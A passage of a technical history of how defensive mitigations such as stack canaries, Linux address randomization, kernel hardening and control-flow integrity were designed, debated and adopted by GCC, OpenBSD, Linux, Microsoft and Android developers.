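The stack canary does well on most of that checklist, but GCC did not include it until February 2006, eight years and two months after the first public code. For much of that time, the people who wanted canaries in GCC were not its maintainers.

### How a canary works

Each active function has its own block of the stack, called a frame. On most processors the stack grows toward lower addresses, while an overflow runs toward higher ones. Etoh and Yoda (2000), in *ProPolice*, proposed this order for a frame, from the highest address to the lowest:

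1. the arguments that the caller passed
2. the return address
3. the saved frame pointer, which records where the caller's frame is
4. the canary
5. arrays, including text buffers
6. all other local variables

The function writes the canary when it starts and checks it just before it returns. If the value has changed, the program reports an attack and stops, since the overflow may have corrupted any amount of other data.

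Etoh and Yoda's addition was to place the arrays next to the canary. If a pointer lies above a buffer, an attacker can overwrite the pointer without reaching the canary. Function arguments have the same weakness, and an existing attack on SuperProbe, a utility that identifies display hardware, exploited it to take control through a function pointer. ProPolice copies vulnerable arguments to the bottom of the frame and makes the function use the copies. It cannot protect a pointer that shares a structure with a text buffer, because C fixes the order of items within a structure.

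StackGuard originally put the canary next to the return address, which left the saved frame pointer exposed below it. In 1999 someone using the name Emsi showed how to exploit this. The attacker points the saved frame pointer to a fake frame, and the program later takes a return address from that frame.

The canary's value matters as well as its position. StackGuard's first canary was a constant, which an attacker could simply include in the overflowing text. Cowan and colleagues went on to develop three alternatives:

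- A random canary is a secret number that the program chooses when it starts. An attacker who can read the program's memory can find it.
- A terminator canary consists of the four values that make C's text functions stop copying, such as the zero byte. The attacker knows the value but cannot write it with one of those functions and keep going. It offers no protection against functions that copy a set number of bytes.
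- A random XOR canary combines a random number with the return address. The check fails if either has changed, so it can also catch an attacker who alters the return address without touching the canary.

ProPolice used random canaries. StackGuard's designers eventually settled on terminator canaries, because they believed that nearly all stack overflows came from text functions.

### StackGuard supplied the idea

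Cowan and colleagues released StackGuard's source code on December 18, 1997, a month before their conference paper, so any lag in adopting canaries should be counted from that date. An intern had written the prototype in a few days. GCC kept the code for entering and leaving a function in a few separate routines, which made the change easy. The prototype worked only on 32-bit x86 processors, which the designers did not consider a serious problem in such a small patch.

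Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD project, wrote on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, that such proposals seemed "hacky" and that he would rather fix the bugs themselves (de Raadt, 1997). He accepted, though, that they would stop some attacks and gain time. GCC's developers also showed little interest, according to *The story of Propolice*, a history by OpenBSD developer Miod Vallat that reproduces many of the emails involved.

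StackGuard's designers therefore maintained it themselves. They used it to build Immunix, a version of Red Hat Linux whose users had canaries by default years before anyone else, but Immunix never became popular. GCC's developers kept reorganizing the parts of the compiler that StackGuard changed, and by 2003 Cowan and colleagues had completely rewritten the patch twice. Anyone who maintains a protection outside the product should expect this kind of rework, even for a small patch.

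### ProPolice was portable but large

Hiroaki Etoh, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, wanted a version that would work on any processor. He put the protection in the part of GCC used for all processors, which works on an intermediate form of the program. That made the patch portable but much bigger. Its main file had more than 2,000 lines, and the patch also changed several of GCC's optimization steps that could otherwise have undone the protection.

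In August 2000, Etoh asked Bugtraq's readers whether it was worth trying to get his stack-smashing protection into GCC (*machine independent protection from stack-smashing attack*, Etoh 2000). He then sent GCC's developers a patch. One of them, Geoff Keating, called it "a large and complex patch for a feature of limited usefulness" and said that full bounds checking already did the same job more generally. He also asked what alternatives Etoh had considered.

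Etoh (2000), in *gcc stack-smashing protector (for gcc-ss-20001101)*, replied that programmers could never find every overflow before release, so a low-overhead check on running programs was the practical answer. He offered to maintain the code and asked what to do next. Ichikawa (2000), a reader of the list, supported him, noting that nobody would be working on StackGuard if bounds checking had solved the problem. Full bounds checking was also far too slow for a distribution to enable for everyone.

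Etoh kept trying, and in May 2001 his *gcc stack-smashing protector (for gcc-2.95.3)* (Etoh, 2001) reported that he had built all of FreeBSD 4.2, including the kernel, and a version of Red Hat 6.2 with the patch. He was also looking for people with other hardware. That October, *Stack-protected gcc* (Tamura, 2001) passed Etoh's request on to users of NetBSD, another Unix-like system. The patch worked on x86, SPARC and PowerPC machines but failed on a PlayStation 2 running Linux.

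Going through a distribution did not help. When a Debian user asked for a GCC package with the patch, a reply in *Bug#149463* (2002) said a Debian bug report was the wrong place to lobby for it and sent the user back to GCC's maintainers.

In January 2003, after yet another version, Joseph Myers (2003) told Etoh on GCC's patch list why he could not expect a proper review. Anyone preparing a patch for a project they don't belong to could use his reply as a checklist:

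- Write the documentation and tests. GCC's developers could review a proposal from those alone, but not from code without them.
- Base the patch on the current development version, not on a release.
- Follow the project's coding rules, and correct any comments copied from other files.
- Choose a general name for the feature. "Propolice" looked like a trademark.
- Explain how it compares with related work, including the bounds checkers under development for GCC.
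- Consider sending only the basic canary first, as Keating had suggested.

Most of these are jobs that a maintainer needs done, even though a research prototype works without them. None of them required changing the idea, and the last would have made the patch much smaller. But Myers wrote this more than two years after Etoh's first submission, and by then Etoh had found people who wanted the whole patch.

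### OpenBSD supplied a whole system for testing

In June 2002 OpenBSD had to publish several security fixes for its recent releases. Its developers began to think they should make bugs harder to exploit as well as remove them. One developer, Federico Schwindt, remembered StackGuard, came across ProPolice, and got it running on x86. De Raadt now supported the idea, but he told Etoh that the code had to work on every processor OpenBSD supported before it could be added, and that it would be disabled at first.

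OpenBSD supported seven processor families at the time. Vallat began with the slowest machines, because problems there would take longest to fix. On a 25 MHz Hewlett-Packard workstation with a Motorola processor, the protected compiler crashed while rebuilding itself. Vallat knew nothing about GCC's internals, but he reduced the failure to a short test program. The next day he gave Etoh an account on a similar machine in his own lab, and later one on a VAX.

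This arrangement exposed errors that testing on x86 could not have revealed. On the Motorola processor, reading or writing memory can also change the stack pointer. ProPolice ignored this and calculated wrong addresses. It also stored large floating-point numbers in the wrong byte order for that machine. It failed on 64-bit SPARC because of the size of the frame pointer register.

Hewlett-Packard's PA-RISC processors had a problem that Etoh could not fix, because their stack grows upward. If a function overflows a buffer belonging to its caller, the overflow runs into the function's own return address, and the function uses that address before the caller checks its canary. To catch this, the program would have had to check before every function call, which Etoh considered far too slow. OpenBSD left canaries off on those processors.

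Building a complete system also raised problems outside the compiler. The routine that reports an attack needed functions from the C library, so the developers moved it there. They also changed the source of the random number, because programs confined to one directory might not be able to open the usual random-number device. The text editor Emacs failed to link. Vallat had also set the build to leave canaries out of the kernel, and wrote that this would change only "over my dead, cold, body".

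The work missed the deadline for OpenBSD 3.2 and went into the source tree on December 2, 2002, enabled by default despite the original plan. A calculator program failed on Alpha machines the next day. Vallat's tests had missed the fault because the command that cleared out old files had left behind a working copy of one component. Two or three fixes a month followed. OpenBSD's 2004 slide *ProPolice/SSP* reports more than 26 bugs found and fixed in ProPolice since its integration.

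OpenBSD 3.3 came out on May 1, 2003, with canaries on by default, five years and four months after StackGuard's first code. In *OpenBSD 3.3 released*, Miller (2003) listed Etoh among the project's developers. Six months after the release, the kernel had canaries too, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Stack cookies and RETGUARD*.

Most of this work was invisible to users. Someone on an OpenBSD list asked what effect ProPolice and three related changes would have on installing and running software. De Raadt (2003), in *recent security changes in openbsd*, answered "Zero", with Emacs as the only exception. He believed protections of this kind had to be automatic and always on, with very little overhead.

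### Why OpenBSD chose ProPolice over StackGuard

In August 2003 Cowan teased de Raadt on Bugtraq for choosing ProPolice without talking to him. De Raadt (2003) replied that he had asked Cowan several times whether StackGuard had ever turned up ordinary bugs, and had twice been told that it had not. ProPolice had found many in OpenBSD, including two overflows in the kernel. De Raadt also liked its reordering of variables and its support for many processors, and said that Etoh, its author, was "very eager". That eagerness mattered because ProPolice still had bugs when OpenBSD adopted it, and the project needed Etoh's help to fix them.

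Cowan (2003) answered that neither tool was better than the other at finding bugs, and that OpenBSD had tried only one of them. He is probably right, because a canary can reveal an overflow only when one happens, so a project that runs thousands of programs with canaries will find more bugs than one that runs a few.

Cowan also showed that OpenBSD's version failed to detect some overflows. He wrote 50 characters into a 7-byte buffer, and the program crashed without a warning from ProPolice, which did not protect functions whose arrays were that short. He blamed the design, arguing that later compiler stages could remove or misplace checks that ProPolice inserted early. The example is weak evidence for that, because ProPolice skipped some functions on purpose to save time. OpenBSD's slide lists the poor method for choosing which functions to skip as a known weakness.

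Meanwhile, at a GCC developers' meeting in May 2003, Cowan and colleagues presented a third version of StackGuard and asked the project to adopt it as a standard feature. In this version, only the code that placed the canary still depended on the processor. They had rebuilt all of Red Hat 7.3 with it and protected every function. In August, Cowan (2003) wrote that the company Immunix was still working to meet GCC's criteria, but GCC never adopted StackGuard.

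### Red Hat supplied code that GCC's maintainers would own

In May 2005 Richard Henderson, a GCC maintainer at Red Hat, posted a new implementation to GCC's patch list. It kept ProPolice's behavior and its option name, *-fstack-protector*, but added 757 lines, compared with 3,197 in IBM's patch. Asked whether it was based on ProPolice, Henderson (2005) said that it was "logically", but that it was "a complete rewrite".

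IBM's patch kept references to the stack in a special form throughout compilation so that it could still move variables late in the process. This interfered with routine simplifications elsewhere in the compiler. Henderson instead decided the position of every variable at the start, which GCC 4's new internal design made easy. In return, he accepted support for fewer processors than IBM's patch had offered. His version worked only where the compiler laid out frames downward, which at first meant 32-bit and 64-bit x86, but GCC accepted it after turning down IBM's.

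Jakub Jelinek, also at Red Hat, wrote the matching changes for the C library in June. On June 24 he posted support for PowerPC, and Henderson (2005) approved it two days later with the reply "Ok", copying in Etoh. Henderson's code is dated June 27 in the change log that Jelinek (2005) edited. By then, GCC's developers had had access to Etoh's patch for more than four and a half years.

On August 3 Ulrich Drepper, another Red Hat engineer, reported that the new code left out the check in functions that end by jumping straight to another function instead of returning. StackGuard's designers had criticized ProPolice for the same gap in 2003. Henderson posted a fix within 40 minutes and committed it less than five hours later, according to GCC's *-fstack-protector does not protect tail call functions* (2005). An outside contributor could perhaps have written the fix as quickly but would have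 had to wait for someone else to accept it.

According to van de Ven (2005) in *Pro Police stack detector and GCC 4.1*, by September Jelinek had copied the feature into Fedora's existing compiler, and Fedora's development version had been using it "for quite some time". Fedora was therefore testing the code on a large collection of programs several months before GCC 4.1 offered it to everyone else as an opt-in feature.

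GCC's maintainers had reasons to accept Henderson's version after refusing Etoh's beyond the fact that Henderson was a colleague. He had a better compiler to work with, which allowed a shorter implementation than Etoh could have written in 2000. OpenBSD had also shown by 2005 that a complete system could run with canaries. In a message to Fedora's developers, Drepper (2005) called IBM's patch "problematic at best", which suggests that the objections to its design were real. But Henderson also knew what the maintainers would accept, and he could adapt the feature to a compiler design that was new even to them.

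Someone with a working prototype may therefore have to give up the code itself. Etoh's layout and option name survived, but little or none of his code did. He stopped updating the patch after GCC 3.4 and moved on to other projects.

### Microsoft owned both the compiler and the product

Microsoft could add canaries to its own C++ compiler without persuading outside maintainers. It did so with an option called /GS, in 2002 according to isopenbsdsecu.re, or in 2003 according to Cowan's later slides. When StackGuard's designers examined the compiled code in early 2003, they found the same XOR method they had used in 1999, with the canary moved to cover the saved frame pointer too.

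Cowan, who later worked on Windows security at Microsoft, reports that people who were at the company at the time say it invented the stack canary independently. He concludes that researchers should patent their work even if they intend to give it away. He also credits Microsoft with bringing canaries into mainstream use several years before Linux, though the gap depends on which milestones are compared. Windows XP Service Pack 2 came out with canaries on in August 2004, 18 months before GCC 4.1 offered them even as an option.

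Microsoft owned both products, so it did not have to convince another project, but it still had to decide that the protection was worth having. Its internal discussions are not public, so outsiders cannot know how much argument that took.

### Widening the protection: -fstack-protector-strong

GCC's new option still had the limitation that Cowan had demonstrated on OpenBSD. By default it protected only functions with a character array of at least 8 bytes. A second option, *-fstack-protector-all*, protected every function, with more overhead. In a related measurement with ProPolice, OpenBSD had found that building the system took 1.3% longer on a kernel with every function protected.

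Google's Chrome OS team used the *all* option for some time, then wanted to recover some of the lost speed. Han Shen, who worked on the team's compiler, wrote an intermediate option, *-fstack-protector-strong*. It protects any function that has a local array of any type or length, or that uses the address of a local variable, since other code could write through that address. Functions with neither are unlikely to overflow, so they run without the check.

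GCC added the option in version 4.9 in April 2014, more than eight years after it first shipped canaries. Kees Cook, also at Google, added support for the option to the Linux kernel's build system the same year. Like Red Hat's engineers, Shen worked for a company that built a complete operating system with GCC, and Chrome OS was using the option before GCC released it.

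## Getting a weaker version accepted: address randomization and kernel hardening in Linux

GCC's maintainers rejected the original code for the stack canary but kept its design. Linux's maintainers accepted address randomization in a much weaker form than its inventors had built, and the engineer who submitted it said it would be strengthened later.

By early 2005 Linux had two rival versions of address space layout randomization (ASLR), both outside the standard kernel. On 32-bit x86, PaX placed the stack and the shared libraries at random positions, each within a 256 MB range. Exec Shield, a set of protections in Red Hat's Fedora kernels, randomized the stack's position within only 2 MB. Its developers had started with 8 MB and reduced the range after it caused problems.

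On January 13, 2005, Linus Torvalds, who decides what goes into the standard kernel, recalled a randomization patch and wrote, "I think it's part of PaX. That's the one I hated." He added that he had not seen the patch for a long time. The discussion was about prelink, a tool that starts programs faster by fixing library addresses in advance, so he probably objected to losing prelink. Arjan van de Ven, who worked on Fedora's version at Red Hat, replied that his code did not break prelink and that he hoped to submit it soon, switched off by default.

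### Counting the positions

Two weeks later, van de Ven (2005) posted six patches in *Patch 0/6 virtual address space randomisation*. They randomized the position of the stack within a 64 KB range and the position of the mapping area, which holds libraries and large files, within a 1 MB range. He left the heap and position-independent programs for a later series.

The number of possible positions depends on alignment as well as range. Van de Ven's code moves the stack in 16-byte steps over a 64 KB range, which gives 65,536 / 16 = 4,096 positions. It moves the mapping area, where libraries are loaded, in 4 KB steps (one memory page) over a 1 MB range, which gives 1,048,576 / 4,096 = 256 positions.

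If the layout stays the same between attempts, as it can when a server replaces crashed processes with copies of itself, an attacker who tries each position once needs on average about half as many guesses as there are positions. If the layout changes every time, the average equals the number of positions. The table assumes that the layout stays the same. The ranges for 2006 and for PaX come from Moser (2006), a persistent critic of the patches.

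| Version, on 32-bit x86 | Stack range | Stack positions | Average guesses | Library range | Library positions | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patches, January 2005 | 64 KB | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1 MB | 256 | 128 |
| Standard kernel, May 2006 | 8 MB | 524,288 | 262,144 | 1 MB | 256 | 128 |
| PaX | 256 MB | 16,777,216 | 8.4 million | 256 MB | 65,536 | 32,768 |

Padding the injected code reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs. If the attacker can put 4 KB of do-nothing instructions in front of the code, each guess covers 256 stack positions, so the first patches leave only 16 places to try. A non-executable stack prevents this attack.

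### The argument over 64 KB

John Richard Moser told the kernel mailing list that 64 KB of randomization was trivial to evade and called the patches "a joke". He wanted PaX's 256 MB straight away, with exemptions for programs that could not work with it. Van de Ven agreed that 64 KB was too small, but he wanted to get the infrastructure into the kernel and tested first. He called the actual numbers "mere finetuning that can be done near the end".

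Torvalds answered that 256 MB was unacceptable on 32-bit machines, where a program has about 3 GB of addresses. He had recently written a mail-search program that loaded 2.8 GB of messages at once. Moser suggested placing the stack lower and using the space above it for other data, but van de Ven pointed out that databases such as Oracle and DB2 tend to reserve 2 GB or more as one contiguous block. Torvalds also preferred small changes because developers could then tell which one had broken a program.

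Moser thought Oracle could simply come with an exemption. Rik van Riel, another kernel developer, replied that a distribution's default has to work for everybody, and that a weak scheme left on is safer than a strong one that people turn off because it breaks their programs. Fedora's retreat from 8 MB supports van Riel. Moser's evidence was that his own desktop computers ran well with 256 MB, which is weak evidence about database servers.

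The critics also wanted PaX to be credited. Julien Tinnes, a researcher at France Telecom, asked van de Ven to mention that the patches were a simplified part of PaX's ASLR. Van de Ven replied that the code came from Exec Shield. He may well have been right about the code, but the idea was PaX's. An acknowledgment would have taken little effort, and kernel developers turned to PaX's work again ten years later.

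### How much the amount matters

Ingo Molnar, who also worked on Fedora's version, argued that adding 2 MB of stack randomization mattered far more than increasing it from 2 MB to 256 MB. He gave the example of a worm that, without randomization, can exploit a flaw with one 100-byte packet per machine. If the stack moves within 2 MB and padding lets each guess cover 100 bytes, the worm needs about 20,000 packets per machine, which makes the attack impractical. A range of 256 MB multiplies that by 128, but Molnar thought that a site that failed to notice 10,000 attack packets would probably not notice 2 million either. He concluded that randomization mainly hinders automated mass attacks and does little against someone who targets one machine or already has an account on it.

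By the same method, van de Ven's original 64 KB comes to about 655 guesses, still far more than the one a worm used to need. In the comments on *Address space randomization in 2.6*, a 2005 news report about the dispute, Brad Spengler objected that attackers would automate the guessing. Spengler wrote grsecurity, a larger set of kernel patches that includes PaX.

Researchers at Stanford University had already shown that an attacker could defeat PaX's randomization by guessing. They needed only the position of the C library, which had 65,536 possibilities on a 32-bit system. According to the passage Moser quoted, they gained control of a remote machine in 216 seconds on average. That implies about 150 guesses a second. At that rate, finding the library among the standard kernel's 256 possible positions would take less than a second on average.

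grsecurity had an answer to this attack. As Moser described it, after a suspicious crash it allowed the server to start only one new process every 30 seconds. At that pace, 32,768 guesses take 11 days, but 128 take just over an hour. Molnar was right that a larger range only multiplies the attacker's time. With a delay between guesses, though, the multiplication can give an administrator days to notice the attack.

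### Which amounts went up

Six days after the first posting, van de Ven (2005) increased the stack randomization in *randomisation-top-of-stack-randomization*, which moved the top of the stack within 8 MB in steps of one page. Torvalds merged the change. A second, smaller offset then shifts the stack pointer within a page, as van de Ven explained on the kernel list in 2006. The 2,048 page positions and 256 positions within each page combine to give the 524,288 possible positions in the table. Randomization became the default in the development kernel 37 days after the first posting.

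Developers later increased the randomization on 64-bit x86, where addresses are plentiful. Kleen's *Increase the variability of the process stack on 64bit architectures* raised the stack range to 1 GB because 8 MB was "not really very random".

Heap randomization took longer. Molnar added it as an option in 2008 but left it off by default because it broke very old programs, according to a commit that Dumazet (2010) quoted. The randomization range was 32 MB, or 8,192 possible positions, and nobody increased it for 64-bit systems until February 2024, as Cook (2024) noted in *x86: Increase brk randomness entropy for 64-bit systems*.

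On 32-bit x86, Linux continued to load libraries at one of 256 possible positions. In 2016, Cashman's patch *x86: mm: support ARCH_MMAP_RND_BITS* made that number adjustable but kept 256 as the default. System owners can now raise it, as codeblog explains, but few are likely to know about the setting.

That left no margin when another part of the kernel changed. From version 5.18, Linux loaded large libraries stored on common file systems at addresses that were multiples of 2 MB, so that it could manage their memory in bigger blocks. The lowest 21 bits of such an address are always zero. Page alignment had already set 12 of them to zero, so the change removed 9 random bits. zolutal reported in *ASLRn't* that 64-bit programs went from 28 random bits to 19. The 32-bit programs had only 8 and lost them all, so their libraries of 2 MB or more loaded at a predictable address. With PaX's 16 bits,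 they would have kept 7, which allows 128 possible addresses.

The fault made at least one attack easier. In July 2024 a message on the oss-sec mailing list pointed out that the security company Qualys had exploited a flaw in OpenSSH, a remote-login program, in a reasonable time because a 32-bit x86 system lacked ASLR. Developers on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, discussed raising the default on 32-bit systems to 16 bits of randomness. The developer who listed this option warned that it might break programs that need a lot of memory. Torvalds had given a similar warning in 2005.

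### The Kernel Self-Protection Project

Spengler and the anonymous author of PaX kept developing grsecurity outside the kernel, largely as a hobby. On November 5, 2015, Cook, a Google engineer, asked for help bringing grsecurity's protections into the standard kernel piece by piece (*Kernel Self Protection Project*, Cook 2015). He reported that an initiative of the Linux Foundation, an industry body, was willing to pay for some of the work. The first features he recommended included PaX's checks on user copies and reference counts.

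The kernel often copies data to and from the memory of ordinary programs. If it gets the length wrong, it can overwrite its own memory or reveal secrets. The new protection compares the length of a copy to or from the kernel's heap with the size of the object there. For the stack, it checks that the copy stays within one function's frame (Cook, 2017, *Linux Kernel Self-Protection*).

Linux 4.8 included these checks in October 2016, eleven months after Cook's message. Corbet (2016) reports in *The status of kernel hardening* that they amounted to about a third of PaX's version. PaX also separated objects that programs may see from purely internal ones, which requires a way to make exceptions. For example, programs should not be able to copy the kernel's whole record of a file, but they may need the file name inside it. PaX handled such cases by first copying the data to the stack. Cook wanted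 an interface that would be easier to maintain, and Torvalds said "this kind of craziness" was why he had never seriously considered merging grsecurity.

Spengler replied in the article's comments that the kernel's developers had just solved a similar problem by allocating memory, copying the data and freeing the memory, which he said, without giving measurements, was much slower than his method. In 2018, Linux 4.16 added a cleaner way to mark exceptions. The original checks were an opt-in build option, so users had them only if their distribution or device maker turned them on.

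The Linux kernel keeps a reference count of how many users an object has and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. An attacker who can keep raising the count may make it overflow and start again from zero. The kernel then frees memory that is still in use, and the attacker can fill it with chosen data. PaX stopped the count at a high value and killed the process responsible, which limited the attack to disrupting service.

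PaX had built this into the kernel's general counter type, *atomic_t*, with exemptions for counters that may safely overflow. When Cook's project tried to bring that code in, the kernel developer Peter Zijlstra objected strongly. PaX's author quoted him as telling Cook, "To me that shows you shouldn't be allowed near atomic_t". The author partly agreed, saying that he had not written the code for the standard kernel and that a competent developer would have seen that it needed a different design.

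The project therefore created a separate type for reference counts alone. This concession reversed PaX's default of protecting every counter that nobody had exempted, since the new type protects only counters that somebody has converted to it. Linux 4.11 included the type in April 2017. Some developers would not use it if it slowed their code, so later that year the full checks became a build option. A faster version let the kernel's developers remove the option, and the checks have been on in every kernel since Linux 5.5 in January 2020. That default came 4 years and 2 months after Cook's message.

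Torvalds resisted other features altogether. Some new processors can stop the kernel from accidentally reading a program's memory or running code from it, and grsecurity imitated this in software for older processors. Torvalds told the 2016 Kernel Summit that he hated these patches. He thought developers already had to find and fix the faulty kernel code because of machines with the new processors, and that these fixes helped everyone. Cook answered that many systems would lack the hardware for years. By early 2017 the standard kernel had software versions for ARM processors but none for x86.

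### Why grsecurity's authors stayed outside

In comments on Corbet's article, Spengler gave ten reasons for not working with Cook's project. He expected that doing so would take thousands of hours of his own time, alongside people who had insulted his work for over a decade, and he ruled out taking the Linux Foundation's money. He also wrote that nobody from the project had contributed to grsecurity, and that the changes they made when copying his code gave him extra work each time he updated his own patches.

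Spengler also doubted that the project's developers could maintain the features they took. Several depended on GCC plugins, and he said nobody in the project had ever written one. If a plugin failed shortly before a kernel release, he expected them to disable it until they could copy his fix. This is his most serious objection, because a protection may not survive the next change to the surrounding code if its maintainers don't understand it.

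Other commenters replied that even good code protects few people if it stays outside the kernel, and that submitting it would save Spengler the work of adapting it to every release. The developer Matthew Garrett sided with Spengler on a narrower point, saying that nobody has to volunteer for abuse. The kernel's maintainers reasonably asked for smaller pieces and cleaner interfaces, since they would have to keep the code working on many types of processor. But those requests created a lot of work, and for years nobody had offered to pay the two people best able to do it on terms they would accept.

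Publishing attacks can help advance a stalled patch. In March 2019, Elena Reshetova of Intel proposed randomizing the position of the kernel's stack. Two years and at least six versions later, Cook wrote in a message archived by Openwall (2021) that the case for the change had become stronger because researchers had since published two attacks that relied on a predictable stack.

### Telling a useful first step from a token one

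Anyone who is offered a weaker version of a protection, or has to offer one, can ask five questions about it.

1. What does it cost an attacker today? The answer should be a number for a realistic attack, such as 655 guesses instead of one.
2. Can someone strengthen it without redesigning it? One small patch was enough to enlarge the stack's range. Converting reference counts took years, but developers could at least list the ones that remained.
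3. Who will take the next step, and when? The stack had van de Ven. The 32-bit libraries had nobody in particular.
4. Would anyone notice if the protection became weaker? "ASLR: enabled" is equally true of 256 positions and 65,536. An automatic test that loaded a large library a few hundred times and counted the different addresses would have caught the fault in Linux 5.18.
5. Is it worth having if the next step never comes? The 32-bit library default was still at its 2005 value 19 years later, so the first version may also be the last.

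## Moving an expensive check into the compiler and the processor

Linux's developers accepted address randomization after its supporters proposed a more limited version. Compiler developers made a similar compromise on control-flow integrity (CFI), which checks a program's jumps as it runs. The original version slowed programs by 16% on average, above both the 5% and the 10% figures, and worked poorly with unmodified libraries. Processor makers later moved part of the check into hardware, so it caused little slowdown on new machines but took much longer to deploy.

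### How the check works

Most jumps and calls have a fixed destination, which nobody can change while the code is read-only. Others take their destination from memory as the program runs. A return does this, and so does an indirect call, in which the program calls whatever function a pointer leads to. An attacker who can overwrite memory can redirect both. Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005), in *Control-Flow Integrity*, protected them in four steps:

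1. Before the program runs, a tool works out a graph of allowed jumps, with a line from each jump to every place it may go.
2. The tool writes a label, a 32-bit number, at each place that an indirect call, jump or return may reach. Places that the same jumps can reach get the same label.
3. Before each of those calls, jumps and returns, the tool inserts a few instructions that compare the label at the destination with the expected one.
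4. If the labels differ, the program stops.

In the paper's example, a function called *sort* sorts numbers in rising or falling order. Its caller passes it a pointer to one of two comparison functions, both of which start with the label 17. Before *sort* uses the pointer, it checks that the function it points to starts with 17. If an attacker has changed the pointer to a function that runs shell commands, the check fails because that function has a different label or none.

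Calls and jumps are the forward edges of the graph, and returns are its backward edges. Labels work less well for returns. The caller runs *sort* twice, so both return points have the same label, and an attacker could make the first run return to the second point. Abadi and colleagues prevented this with a shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of each return address in memory that the rest of the program cannot change.

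CFI's designers assumed that an attacker could change any data in memory at any moment. Even then, the labels work if they appear nowhere else in the code and the program can neither alter its own code nor execute data. None of 18 test attacks succeeded. The designers also examined real attacks by hand and concluded that CFI would have stopped most, including the Blaster and Slammer worms. It would not have stopped Nimda, which used badly parsed input to start a command shell by a route that the control-flow graph allows.

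Adding the shadow stack raised the average overhead from 16% to 21%. It slowed the gzip compression program by 5% and the GCC compiler by 11%, compared with 729% and 1,900% for earlier protected shadow stacks.

The designers also sketched processor instructions that would do the label check, but did not expect to get them soon. A year later, Budiu, Erlingsson and Abadi showed in *Architectural Support for Software-Based Protection* (2006) how modest changes to a processor could replace the checking code with single instructions.

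### Why coarse checks are cheaper and weaker

To draw an exact graph, a tool has to know every function that each pointer might lead to. *SoK: Runtime Integrity* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) calls this an open challenge for complex programs. Many practical versions therefore allow some jumps that the program would never make. A very coarse version uses one label for all function starts and another for all the places a function may return to. It needs little analysis, and separately compiled modules fit together easily because they use the same labels. Abadi and colleagues thought even this version was useful because it prevents jumps into the middle of functions.

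Suppose a program can call 2,000 functions through pointers, and only two of them compare numbers. An exact graph limits an attacker who controls the pointer in *sort* to those two harmless functions, while a single label allows all 2,000, one of which may well start another program. Houy and Bartel's *Twenty years later* reports that researchers have built attacks from the jumps that coarse versions permit. Other researchers have defeated even exact graphs, using only legitimate destinations.

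### Compilers protect fewer jumps at lower cost

Tice, Roeder and colleagues built the first versions of CFI for production compilers, which they described in *Enforcing Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity in GCC & LLVM* (2014). Most of them worked at Google, and one, Úlfar Erlingsson, had helped invent CFI at Microsoft. They thought earlier prototypes made assumptions that large projects could not accept. Some prototypes required developers to recompile everything after changing one file, or did not support libraries that load while the program runs.

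Their main concession was to leave returns unprotected. They argued that canaries and other measures already protected the stack, and that attackers had moved on to attacking pointers elsewhere in memory.

C++ programs have many such pointers. An object whose class has replaceable functions holds a pointer to a table of those functions. If a program frees an object but keeps using it, an attacker may be able to fill the freed memory with a pointer to a fake table. The version for GCC checks that the pointer leads to a table belonging to the expected class or one of its descendants. For example, code that expects a "shape" may receive a "rectangle". The program builds its lists of valid tables when it starts and extends them when it loads a library.

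This caused trouble in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. Chromium hides many internal names from other modules, so the program could have several incomplete lists for one class. The program then stopped when it compared a valid pointer with the wrong list. The developers found no reliable way to keep a single list, so they had to redesign the check to handle several.

They also had to reduce the overhead. The check initially added 19.2% to the running time of the slowest benchmark. Having the compiler turn some indirect calls into direct ones reduced the overhead to 10.8%, and building the checking library into the program reduced it to 8.7%. A separate version for the LLVM compiler also covered ordinary function pointers and slowed one browser benchmark by about 4%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 16% from 2005, because the original also checked returns.

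GCC's version made little difference to shipped software. The standard compiler doesn't include it, so developers have to rebuild GCC to get it, and Houy and Bartel found no programs that used it. The LLVM work led to the version that Android uses.

### Control Flow Guard

Microsoft chose a coarser check for Windows. Its compiler lists the functions that a program may call indirectly and adds a check before each indirect call. Microsoft's *Control Flow Guard for platform security* explains that Windows maintains the list while the program runs and stops the program if a call's destination is not on it. Any function on the list passes, whether or not it suits the call.

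In return, Microsoft avoided much of the compatibility problem. Protected programs still run on versions of Windows without the feature. Protected and unprotected modules can also run together, although each unprotected module may leave a gap in the protection.

The feature appeared in a compiler preview in November 2014, described in Microsoft's *Visual Studio 2015 Preview*. Trend Micro's *An In-depth Look at Control Flow Guard Technology in Windows 10* reports that Microsoft enabled it by default in Windows 10 and in an update to Windows 8.1 released the same month. This first default came nine years after the original paper, even though two of the four inventors had worked at Microsoft's research laboratory. Other companies' programs do not get the check automatically, because the compiler option is off until a developer turns it on, according to Microsoft's */guard (Enable Control Flow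 Guard)*.

### How many programs have CFI

A compiled program has no flag to show that it contains CFI, so Houy and Bartel wrote a tool, SeeCFI, that looks for signs of it. SeeCFI first searches for the names of two functions that LLVM's multi-module version of CFI needs. If they are missing, it reconstructs the paths through the program and looks for a comparison that leads either to a call to the address under test or to stopping the program. To find software shadow stacks on Arm processors, it looks for functions that save and reload the return address through one reserved register.

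They applied the tool to 102 system images containing about 610,000 binaries (program and library files). The share of C and C++ binaries with forward-edge CFI on Google's phones rose as follows:

| Android version | Year | Share with forward-edge CFI |
|---|---|---|
| First versions with CFI | 2018 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 2019 | 7% |
| 11 | 2020 | 20.1% |
| 12 | 2021 | 26.8% |
| 13 | 2022 | 28.7% |

By Android 13, 31.6% of binaries had software shadow stacks, but only about half of the binaries with forward-edge CFI also had a shadow stack. Samsung's phones had lower shares, mainly because Samsung adds a third more binaries and most of those have no CFI. GrapheneOS focuses on security, but its shares were no higher than Google's.

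Forward-edge CFI was almost absent from desktop Linux in 2022, at 0.22% of binaries in Debian and 0.08% in Ubuntu. Even these figures may be too high. When Houy and Bartel tested the tool on Linux images from before LLVM had CFI, it wrongly reported CFI in 110 of 80,770 binaries (0.14%), all of them kernel modules. Most of the binaries it flagged in the newer images were also part of the kernel, so many of them could be false positives too.

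The Android figures are more reliable because the tool's results contained no errors when checked against Android 13's build files. But a share of binaries is only a rough measure of safety. A media player that opens files from strangers counts the same as a utility that nobody attacks, and some binaries may have no indirect calls to protect.

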